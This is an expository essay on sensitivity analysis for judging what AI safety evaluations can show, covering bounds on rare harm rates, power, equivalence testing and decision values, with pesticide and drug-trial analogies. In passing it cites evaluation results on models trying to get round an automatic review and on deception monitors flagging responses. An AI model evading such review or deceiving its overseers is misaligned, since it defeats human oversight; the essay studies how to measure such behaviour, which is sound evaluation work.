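# Sensitivity analysis for judging whether an existing evaluation can answer a safety question

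## What it means for an evaluation to be able to answer a question

An AI safety evaluation tests what a model does, or can do, to inform a decision such as whether to release it. Every evaluation leaves some possibilities open, and sensitivity analysis identifies which ones. Its methods come largely from medical trials and experimental psychology. The analysis matters most when an evaluation finds no harm, because there may be little harm to find or the test may have been too small to find any.

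Suppose a model answers 100 independent prompts, meaning that its response to one carries no information about its response to another, and none of the responses is harmful. If the model's true harm rate were 3%, the probability of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher harm rate would make it even less likely. By convention, statisticians reject a possible value when the data would be that improbable under it, so the 100 harmless responses rule out harm rates above about 3%.

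Whether finding no harmful responses in a sample of 100 answers a safety question depends on the harm rate that matters for the decision. It is enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 20, since a model with that rate would produce no harmful responses in the sample only about 0.6% of the time. But a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would get the same result about 90% of the time, so the evaluation can't rule that rate out. That rate is not negligible for a product, because a service that gives a million responses a day would give about a thousand harmful ones.

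An evaluation can answer a question if it rules out the decision value, the value at which the decision would change.

### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, prompts or tasks, called items, used to give different models the same test. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success or a harm. In automated evaluation the grader is often a language model, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. A null result means that the tester did not find the harmful behaviour or difference they were looking for.

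The significance level is the false-alarm rate the tester accepts. At the usual 5%, a tester comparing two equally capable models will wrongly find a difference no more than one time in twenty.

A confidence interval contains the values that a statistical test would not reject, given the data. In the 100-prompt case, it runs from zero to about 3%. The usual 95% confidence level means that if the evaluation were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This rate is guaranteed only if the tester fixed the plan in advance. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated researchers who checked their data 100 times and stopped at the first "significant" result. These simulated researchers raised a false alarm in 37.6% of studies, compared with the nominal 5%.

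Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. Evaluators often aim for 80% power. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed that figure as a default and hoped that people would ignore it whenever they had a better basis for choosing.

Power always refers to a particular question, and one test can be strong for one question and weak for another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model's harm rate is 1%, the set has only about a 23% chance of detecting that a newer model has halved it. Yet a clean run on the same 520 prompts rules out harm rates above 0.57%. A developer who wants to show improvement should look for a larger test, while one who wants to show that the rate is below 1% may already have what they need. (Kaur's is a single-author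 preprint that claims no new mathematics, and the 1% is an assumed rate.)

Statistical significance alone is a poor guide to whether an evaluation can answer a question. Patra and Jha describe an imaginary school district that will buy a reading app only if it raises scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations. App users score 0.30 standard deviations higher in a trial with 100 pupils per group, and 0.03 higher in a trial with 10,000 per group. Both trials have a p-value of 0.034, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the app did nothing. To decide, the district has to check where each trial's confidence interval lies relative to 0.2. The small trial's interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the district still doesn't know whether to buy. The large trial shows that the gain is too small to justify buying the app. A non-significant result needs the same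 comparison, because it does not by itself show that there is no effect. To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect at least as large as a margin chosen beforehand.

### Two meanings of "sensitivity analysis"

The phrase has two established meanings, and people who use it do not always make clear which one they have in mind.

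In the literature on planning experiments, a sensitivity analysis finds which effects a fixed design could detect. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, describes a "sensitivity power analysis" as one that holds the sample size, significance level and desired power constant and solves for the effect size. In his example, a psychology study with 15 people in each of two groups has 90% power only for differences of at least 1.23 standard deviations. If the true difference were zero, the study could reject only differences larger than about 0.7, and effects of that size, such as "people become aggressive when they are provoked", are obvious without a study. Lakens adds that the calculation means little until the researcher compares it with the smallest effect of interest, or at least with the effects that are realistic to expect.

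The *E9(R1) Guideline*, a drug-trial standard from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), defines sensitivity analysis as a series of analyses that explore how robust a trial's conclusions are to departures from its modelling assumptions and to limitations in its data. One form, tipping-point analysis, looks for the departure that would reverse the conclusion. ICH also recommends changing assumptions in a structured way, since an analyst who alters several at once may not be able to tell which one affected the result.

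The 100-prompt case shows why a judgement about a null result needs both. The 3% bound assumes that the grader catches every harmful output. If it catches only half, 100 outputs without a flag rule out only harm rates above about 6%, so the result no longer answers the question about 1 in 20. The tipping point is a catch rate of about 59%.

The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose the 100 prompts were 10 requests, each worded 10 ways, and the model treated all wordings of a request alike. The test would then amount to 10 trials, and a clean result could not rule out harm rates up to about 26%. An evaluator who calculates only the bound will report 3% in all of these situations, but one who only varies the assumptions may find that the conclusion barely changes and still not know whether the test was large enough to be informative.

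### What the design could exclude and what the data did exclude

The expected excluded range is the set of values that a design is likely to rule out, calculated without using its result. The observed excluded range is the set that the data actually rule out. An evaluator who knows the number of items and has some basis for assuming a true rate can calculate the expected range before running a test, or for a published test whose results are not public.

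The two can come apart even in a well-run test. Suppose the decision value is 1 in 20 and the model's true harm rate is 1 in 100. With 100 independent prompts and a perfect grader, these are the possible outcomes:

| Harmful outputs in 100 | Chance of this outcome | Data rule out rates above | Is 1 in 20 excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 2.9% | Yes |
| 1 | 37% | 4.7% | Yes |
| 2 | 18% | 6.2% | No |
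| 3 or more | 8% | 7.6% or higher | No |

So the design has about a 74% chance of excluding a harmful-output rate of 1 in 20. This is its power for this question, somewhat below the customary 80%. Once the data are in, whether the test excludes that rate depends on the number of harmful outputs observed, not on the power. Two evaluators could run the same test on the same model and reach different answers, because one harmful output is few enough to exclude 1 in 20 and two are not.

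The expected range is used to choose an evaluation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats evaluations as experiments and suggests that anyone with a fixed number of questions should calculate the smallest difference those questions could reliably detect, then decide whether the evaluation is worth running. Kaur argues similarly that before red-teaming a model, which means attacking it to provoke harmful output, a laboratory can know what a clean result would allow it to claim.

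People often confuse the two ranges after a null result by treating the observed effect as the true effect and calculating the study's power from it. Lakens advises researchers to refuse when journal editors ask for this number, because it adds no information beyond the p-value. For a simple z-test with a p-value of exactly 0.05, it is always 50%. He recommends reporting the power for the smallest effect of interest instead.

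### The order of questions

General guidance for AI evaluators does not cover this judgement. The International Network's document leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The steps below put the standard statistical ideas in a workable order.

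1. What value would change the decision?
2. Would the test have registered the effect if it were there?
3. Does the excluded range cover the decision value? If it does, the question is answered.
4. If not, do the saved records hold information that nobody has used?
5. If not, would an affordable repeat suffice?
6. If not, the question needs a new design.

Evaluators need to choose the decision value before seeing the data, because someone who chooses it afterward can nearly always find one that the test excludes. The International Network likewise asks evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they run any tests.

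Question 2 comes before any comparison of numbers because a test that cannot detect a behaviour will find nothing at any sample size. The usual check is a positive control, a case known to have the property in question. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never report how often their procedure detects them, and argues that a null result cannot be weighed without that figure. I would make the slightly weaker claim that, without it, the excluded range depends on an untested assumption.

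Questions 4 to 6 are ordered from least to most effort. Recalculating takes an analyst's time, a repeat requires another run, and a new design can take months. Recalculation is worth trying because simple averages often leave information unused. In its report AI 800-3, NIST fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases the statistical models quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

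In the 100-prompt case, suppose the decision value is 1 in 1,000 and a positive control has shown that the grader works. The 100 harmless responses exclude only rates above 3%, so the answer to question 3 is no, and no new way of counting them will lower that bound to 0.1%. A repeat with fresh prompts of the same kind could, because about 3,000 responses, all harmless, would exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. The evaluator should still check the expected range first, because a model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 would have only about a 22% chance of producing no harmful outputs on 3,000 prompts. If the decision value were 1 in a million, the evaluator would need about three million independent prompts. Few evaluators could write or collect that many, so that question needs a new design.

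In two situations, an evaluation should be repeated before its results are reanalyzed. One is when the records are missing, because an outsider can recalculate little from a percentage in a report. Missing records may be common. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one endpoint with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and none with the information needed to tell how much the trials depended on one another.

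The other case is when the result rests on a single run. Language models usually produce outputs by random sampling, and a run's result also depends on settings, software and sometimes the people who carry it out. A better analysis can narrow the uncertainty about what happened in that run, but it cannot show how much a second run's result would have differed. Without a second run, a narrower interval may only make a chance result look precise.

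## Turning the safety question into a quantity and a decision value

The question "is the model safe on this?" is too vague for anyone to name the value that would change a decision. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot is safe on questions about medicines. Before any test can help, the developer has to say what counts as a failure, whose questions matter, what to count, and what failure rate is too high.

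Pesticide regulators have already done this for a similarly vague word. European law allows a pesticide to be approved only if it has no "unacceptable" effects on honeybee colonies, but gives no number. *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (Adriaanse, Arce and colleagues, 2023) describes how officials defined the word. They specified what to protect (the colony), what to measure (its size), where and when, and the largest acceptable reduction (10%). The developer can specify the same parts for the chatbot. The table shows this for two versions of the question, using invented values.

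| Part | Honeybees | Is the rate below 1 in 1,000? | Is the rate no worse than the previous model's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event or attribute | Colony size | Response gives a dose above the label's maximum | The same |
| Unit of counting | Colony | Response | Response |
| Population | Colonies at the edge of a treated field, at any time | Dosage questions from users in an ordinary month | The same questions, put to both models |
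| Target quantity | Percentage reduction against untreated sites | Share of responses with the event | New model's share divided by the old model's |
| Decision value | 10% | 0.1% | 1.25 |

A grader must be able to recognise the event in a single response. A dose above the label's maximum qualifies, but it doesn't cover other failures, such as missing a dangerous drug combination. The developer should count those separately, because a pooled rate can fall while the most dangerous failure becomes more common. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives similar advice for any construct with sub-components.

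The choice of population matters as much, and evaluators can easily default to whatever population the available benchmark covers. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a large collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Finding no failures on such prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate in ordinary use unless the evaluator can defend an assumption that links benchmark results to ordinary use. Kaur notes that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The benchmarks might still be close to what real attackers send, and nobody seems to have published enough real attack traffic to check.

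### An absolute rate and a comparison

The two chatbot questions sound alike but can have opposite answers. If the old model's rate was 4 in 1,000 and the new model's is 3 in 1,000, the new model is no worse than the old one but fails the 1-in-1,000 standard. If the rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the new model meets the standard, but its rate is five times the old model's.

The comparison also needs a margin. Even when two models have the same harm rate, no finite test can show that the new one isn't slightly worse, so the developer has to say how much worse would matter. The table uses a ratio of 1.25. The obvious alternative is a fixed difference, but this allows a much larger relative increase when the starting rate is low. An allowance of one extra harmful response per 1,000 lets a rate of 2 in 1,000 rise by 50%, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 rise to 11 times its starting value.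 Either kind of margin can also accumulate across releases. If each release is allowed to be 25% worse than the one before, the rate could triple in five releases, so it is safer to compare every release with one fixed model or to add an absolute ceiling.

Developers routinely ask the comparative question. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on most of its honesty tests. For one of these tests, it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. This summary gives the direction of the changes, but whether the exceptions are a concern depends on how large a decline would matter for each behaviour.

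### The unit of counting

A rate in an AI evaluation usually has several possible denominators. One example, which Kaur analyses, is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts, and on four of them its response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

However, Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the total could be anything from 4 (one per flagged prompt) to 20 (all five on each), or between 0.24% and 1.2% of the sample. The card therefore doesn't show whether the rate in the sample was above or below a decision value of 1 in 200 responses, let alone whether the true rate was. In one of the four cases, according to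 the card, about half of the sampled responses were affected, which suggests that responses to the same prompt tend to go wrong together.

Kaur treats the rate per response as the one that matters for deployment, since responses are what users receive. That is right for the medicine chatbot, where most people ask once, but less clearly right for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. If a prompt works 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. For that threat, the developer would do better to measure the share of prompts that succeed at least once in a fixed number of attempts.

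Sometimes the unit is even larger, such as a whole series of probes. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a model a hundred probes and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial, because the probes depend on one another. A second trial would have to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state.

The decision value has to be in the same unit as the count. If a typical conversation contains ten responses and errors occur independently, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 responses means that about 1 in 100 conversations contain an error. A developer who compared the rate per response with a limit meant for conversations would underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten.

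### A fixed benchmark and the wider population of questions

Even with the unit settled, a score can refer to two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

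Suppose a model always answers 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and always gets the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80% every time the test is run. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because a different draw of 200 questions from the same population might have included 30 that the model gets wrong, or 50. The 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 74% to 86%.

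In general, if an evaluator draws *n* questions at random and runs each one *k* times, the variances of the two estimates are:

- benchmark accuracy: *W* / (*nk*)
- generalized accuracy: *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nk*)

Here *W* is the average variance in a model's results across runs of the same question, and *B* is the variance between questions in its chance of success. The generalized interval is wider because it includes the term *B* / *n*, which comes from the choice of questions. Only adding questions reduces this term, since more runs of the same questions shrink only the other one.

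How much this matters varies from task to task. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, describes two tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. One asks about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task the models were more consistent when they met the same question again, and their performance varied more from one question to another. So an evaluator who wants to generalize from the table task gains less from extra runs and more from extra questions. (NIST separated the two sources of variation with a mixed model, a regression that estimates both at once.)

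The same distinction applies to harm. A developer who has patched 50 known attacks and wants to know whether the patches work can reasonably use the narrower interval, because the question is only about those 50. The medicine chatbot's users will write their own questions, so the wider interval is the right one for both versions of its safety question. The choice of interval can change the result of a comparison. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even the wider interval covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the benchmark consists of attacks, the interval covers more attacks of the same kind but not ordinary use.

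### Choosing the decision value

For a difference or a change, statisticians call the decision value the smallest effect size of interest. Any smaller effect is negligible for the purpose at hand. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that there is no universal rule for choosing this value, but researchers have found several ways to justify one.

The most direct way to choose a decision value is to ask the people affected. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) gives the example of lower back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. They start to describe themselves as "slightly better" rather than "equal" at a change of 9 millimetres, so a treatment that achieves less has not helped them noticeably. Another way is to work back from a mechanism. Tomek and colleagues imagine a drug that halves the force of a muscle, possibly by making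 it more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force this way would take a shift of about 0.3 pH units, so a researcher could cautiously set the limit at 0.1. If the measured shift is reliably smaller than that, acidity does not explain the loss of force.

The decision value can also come from weighing costs and benefits. Patra and Jha's imaginary school district chose its 0.2 standard deviations this way, because a smaller gain would not justify the licences and the teachers' time. This is probably the most useful approach for a harm rate. If the medicine chatbot answers 50,000 dosage questions a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 50 answers that recommend an excessive dose. If one in 50 of the people who receive such an answer comes to harm, that is one injury a month. Both inputs are guesses, but stating them lets other people challenge them.

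*Meaningful Associations Redux* also lists the norms of a discipline among the acceptable grounds. Drug regulators, for example, treat two versions of a medicine as interchangeable only if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. AI safety has few such norms, and anyone borrowing one from another field would need to justify that choice.

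A weaker justification for a threshold is the budget. Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017) observes that most psychological theories do not specify which effects are too small to matter, so the sample a researcher can afford often sets the threshold. With 100 people in each group and 80% power, the threshold is about 0.4 standard deviations. In a safety decision, the budget should affect only the calculation of what the test can exclude. A developer who can pay for 300 prompts can exclude a harm rate of 1% if all the responses are clean, but the price of prompts has no bearing on whether 1% is tolerable.

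However the evaluator justifies the limit, they have to set it before seeing the data. Suppose the chatbot gives 2 excessive doses in 2,000 independent responses. The data rule out rates above about 0.31%, so they don't show that the rate is below a limit of 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who had not fixed the limit could now settle on 1 in 300, and the model would pass. The test's stated 5% error rate would then no longer apply. The evaluator could also change the definition of the event, the population or the unit after seeing the results, so they should write those down in advance too.

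A numerical decision value still needs a clear target quantity. Anthropic's criterion for AI that speeds up AI research is a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, so the decision value is a ratio of 2. An estimate with an interval from 1.1 to 1.8 would exclude that value, and one with an interval from 0.9 to 2.3 would not. But the ratio has to refer to the pace of progress as a whole. If coding took half of the researchers' time and AI made it twice as fast, the work overall would go only about 1.33 times as fast. The evaluator also has to decide how long "sustained" is and estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI.

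When a framework sets no numerical limit, a study can estimate an effect but can't show whether that effect is acceptable. The European bee guidance has a 10% limit for honeybees, but lists the limit for bumblebees and solitary bees as "Undefined" because officials thought they had too little data to choose one. A researcher can still run a field study on bumblebees and report which reductions it rules out. But without a limit, nobody can calculate how many fields the study needs or its power for the regulatory question, or determine whether the pesticide has passed. The officials asked for more field studies so that the data might eventually support a limit. An AI framework that forbids "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker leaves evaluators in the same position until someone defines the term numerically.

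In the honeybee case, the European Commission and the member states agreed on the 10%. The European Food Safety Authority, which issued the guidance, gave scientific advice but describes such goals as outside its remit (EFSA, 2023). How much harm to accept is partly a question of values, and an evaluation team has no special authority over that part.

### Who bears the burden of proof

When a test is too weak to reach the decision value, the outcome depends on which claim was assumed at the start, not on the decision value.

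Suppose the old and new chatbots each answer 1,000 dosage questions, and the old one gives 2 excessive doses and the new one 5. A difference test, which assumes that the models are equal, gives a p-value of about 0.45. The difference is not significant, but this doesn't show that the new model is no worse, because the 95% interval for the ratio of its rate to the old model's runs from about 0.4 to 26. An equivalence test instead assumes that the new model is worse by at least the margin, here a ratio of 1.25, and these data are far from sufficient to reject that assumption.

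For years, honeybee field studies in Europe followed the first principle. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that none of 63 studies of neonicotinoid insecticides had enough power to detect a 7% reduction in colony size, the limit in EFSA's earlier guidance. Fewer than 27% had enough power to detect a reduction of more than 35%, which regulators consider critical for a colony's survival. EFSA had asked for 80% power in 2013, but the member states did not support that guidance, and none of the field studies in a 2018 reassessment of three neonicotinoids reached that level of power.

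In 2023 EFSA recommended equivalence tests instead. These tests start from the assumption that the pesticide shrinks colonies by more than 10%, and the company has to show otherwise. Two invented studies that both estimate a 4% reduction illustrate the effect of the change. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

| | Weak study | Strong study |
|---|---|---|
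| Estimated reduction | 4% | 4% |
| Standard error | 10 points | 2 points |
| Difference test (5% error rate) | No significant effect, so it passes | Significant effect, so it fails |
| Largest reduction not ruled out (20% error rate) | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| Equivalence test with a 10% limit | Fails | Passes |

A company benefits from running a worse study under the difference test, but has a reason to pay for a better one under the equivalence test. Adriaanse and colleagues note that with the equivalence test, regulators no longer need to set a minimum sample size, because a study that is too small fails to show low risk. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* (2013) makes the same case for genetically modified crops, where equivalence testing is sometimes called "proof of safety".

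EFSA chose the 20% error rate in the table. At that rate, a pesticide that shrinks colonies by exactly 10% has a one-in-five chance of passing. An evaluator has to set this rate as well as the decision value, and the natural guide is how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs 915 clean responses to choose between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 to choose between 0.1% and 0.05%.

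The main objection to reversing the burden is that harmless products will fail. In *Using equivalence tests in higher tier studies of honey bees* (2024), Hotopp and colleagues accepted the reversal because field studies follow laboratory results that already point to harm. But a harmless pesticide usually failed EFSA's test in their simulations. To allow for natural variation, they proposed measuring the reduction from the lower end of the confidence interval for untreated colonies.

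Wintermantel and colleagues reply that the critics simulated studies half the usual size, and that the critics' alternative mostly amounts to a more lenient error rate. With six sites per group, which is typical, the alternative would pass about half of the pesticides that shrink colonies by 12%. Noisier data would also make it easier to pass, because they widen the interval for the untreated colonies. Simulations by Wintermantel and colleagues, based on the untreated colonies in a single field study, suggest that EFSA's test would need about nine sites per group to clear a harmless pesticide 80% of the time, and about 34 to clear one that truly shrinks colonies by 5%. The reply seems right on the statistics, but 34 sites per group would be expensive, and the revised guidance is still not binding.

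An AI developer faces the same trade-off, since a small test will often fail to show that a safe model is safe. EFSA treats a pesticide that fails its test as high risk because laboratory tests have already given reason to suspect harm. Where no earlier evidence points to harm, a developer could fairly call the same result unresolved and collect more data. The 2 and 5 excessive doses in 1,000 responses would be such a case, and it would be wrong to report them as "no worse than the previous model".

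## What a test can exclude about the rate of a harmful behaviour

If the trials in a test are independent, the number of trials and the number of harmful responses are enough to work out which harm rates the test excludes. The easiest case is a clean run, one with no harmful responses, like the 100 harmless responses that ruled out rates above 3%. If the true harm rate is *p*, a clean run of *n* responses has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

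(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. This approximation, known as the rule of three, works well for more than about 30 trials. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 2.3 at 90%.

For a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, and the shortcut gives 0.58%. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur compares, a Chinese-language part of SafetyBench, has 2,100 items, so a clean run on it would give a limit of 0.14%, or 1 in 701. But SafetyBench is multiple-choice, so that limit would apply to how often a model picks a wrong answer, not how often it writes something harmful.

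The bound is an upper limit on the harm rate, not an estimate of it, so a high bound may only mean that the test was small. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance applies the rule of three to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. If 300 people took the drug in trials and none had the side effect, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 100, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

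AI developers sometimes report that they observed zero cases without giving an upper bound on the rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object to this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, writing that "Zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a 2025 study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, they exclude rates above about 1 in 935. Another example is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety document which gives 0.0% as the share of samples in which the model tried to get round an automatic review. Calculating a bound from a percentage like this also requires the number of samples. Zero cases in 50 samples would exclude only rates above 5.8%, while zero in 50,000 would exclude rates above 0.006%.

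### One or more harmful responses

The same reasoning works when the count isn't zero. The upper bound is then the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 5% probability. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound. For *x* harmful responses in *n* trials, it is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*, which any statistics package can calculate. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the two-sided version, which leaves 2.5% at each end. Its upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of the same distribution, and its lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* and *n* − *x* + 1.

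| Harmful responses | Approximate 95% upper bound | 520 trials | 2,100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.57% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 0.91% | 0.23% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1.21% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 1.48% | 0.37% |

A single harmful response raises the bound by more than half, so the bound can move abruptly during a test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows this for one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The model produced no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where the interval jumped. The example also shows that a bound applies only to the settings used in the test.

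With enough trials, a test can exclude low rates as well as high ones. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 system card, in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval for the flag rate runs from about 0.15% to 0.20%. To find harmful outputs too rare to turn up by chance, Nazeri and colleagues steer the model towards them on a given prompt, then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the ones they find. The true harm rate for that prompt can't be lower than this sum, but calculating the sum requires access to the model's internals.

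Clopper-Pearson intervals are "exact", meaning that they contain the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason, but that they are wider or need a larger sample. They still seem worth using for rare harms, because the usual textbook approximation, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of zero width when a test finds no instances of the behaviour.

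An evaluator also has to decide in advance between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval. If none of 520 prompts produces the harmful behaviour, the upper limit is 0.57% for the one-sided bound and 0.71% for the two-sided interval. The one-sided bound is suitable when the only question is whether the rate is below a limit. *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* (Feldman and Cousins, 1998) shows what goes wrong when a researcher chooses after seeing the data. In its example, a physicist reports a 90% upper limit if the result is small and a 90% two-sided interval if it is large. For a wide range of true values, these intervals contain the true value only 85% of the time, because the physicist has a 10% chance of error on one side and another 5% on the other.

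### How often an unsafe model would pass

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ also gives the chance that a model with harm rate *p* produces no harmful responses in a test. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability.

| True harm rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | Trials that bring it below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
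| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 299,572 |

A model that gives a harmful response once in 1,000 times is more likely than not to pass a test of AdvBench's size, and bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 trials. For each tenfold drop in the harm rate, the evaluator needs about ten times as many trials. (Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, assumes these harm rates for illustration.)

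The chance that a model with a clean result is unsafe is different from the 59%, because it also depends on how common unsafe models were to begin with. Suppose half of the models a laboratory tests have a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and the rest never cause harm. After a clean run on 520 prompts, the chance that a model is one of the harmful ones falls from 50% to 37%. If only one model in 100 was harmful before testing, the chance falls from 1% to 0.6%.

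### How strong the evidence needs to be

Feldman and Cousins stress that confidence bounds describe how probable the data are under a hypothesis, whereas someone making a decision may want to know how probable the hypothesis is given the data. A bound therefore doesn't give the probability that a model is unsafe. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief and a likelihood ratio.

Let *p₁* be an unacceptable harm rate and *p₀* an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is the probability of that result at the unacceptable rate, divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

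Λ = [(1 − *p₁*) / (1 − *p₀*)]ⁿ

The ratio is the probability of a clean run at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a smaller ratio is stronger evidence for the acceptable rate. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, a clean run on 520 prompts has a 59% chance at the first rate and a 77% chance at the second. The ratio is 0.77, so the result is only weak evidence. If both rates are ten times higher, the ratio is 0.073, and a clean run shifts the odds towards the acceptable rate by a factor of nearly 14. Both rates refer to harm that the test detects, so a test that misses most harm brings them closer together and makes a clean run weaker evidence.

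How small the ratio has to be depends on two more inputs. Let *O* be the prior odds, the probability that the model is unacceptable divided by the probability that it is acceptable. After a clean run, the odds are *O* × Λ. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model, divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If a needless delay costs 1 unit, then the expected cost of releasing is the probability that the model is unacceptable times *L*, and the expected cost of delaying is the probability that it is acceptable. Releasing costs less when the odds are below 1/*L*, so the evaluator needs:

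Λ ≤ 1 / (*L* × *O*)

For Kaur's regulator, who has even odds and an *L* of 100, this threshold is 0.01, which is where the figures of 915 and 9,204 clean responses come from. The answer is very sensitive to the prior. For harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, these are the numbers of clean responses that the same regulator would need:

| Prior probability that the model is unacceptable | Threshold for Λ | Clean responses needed |
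|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 9,204 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 4,813 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 21 |

Someone who is already 99% sure that the model is acceptable needs only 21 prompts, which amounts to deciding without a test. If they are slightly surer, the threshold exceeds 1 and the rule recommends release with no test at all. The arithmetic is valid, but the decision then depends almost entirely on the prior, and a developer's confidence in its own model is not a good basis for one. I would trust the formula more for finding out which prior a decision depends on. A developer that wants to release after 520 clean prompts can work out how sure it would have had to be beforehand that the model was acceptable, and then try to defend that number.

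### Which acceptable rate to compare with

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. That is a reason to use half when comparing two models, but it does little to establish what rate would be acceptable in a single model. The table shows how much the choice matters when the unacceptable rate is 1%.

| Acceptable rate | Λ for 0 harmful in 520 | Λ for 1 harmful in 520 | Clean responses needed for Λ ≤ 0.01 |
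|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (half) | 0.073 | 0.15 | 915 |
| 0.1% (one tenth) | 0.0090 | 0.091 | 509 |
| 0 | 0.0054 | Infinite | 459 |

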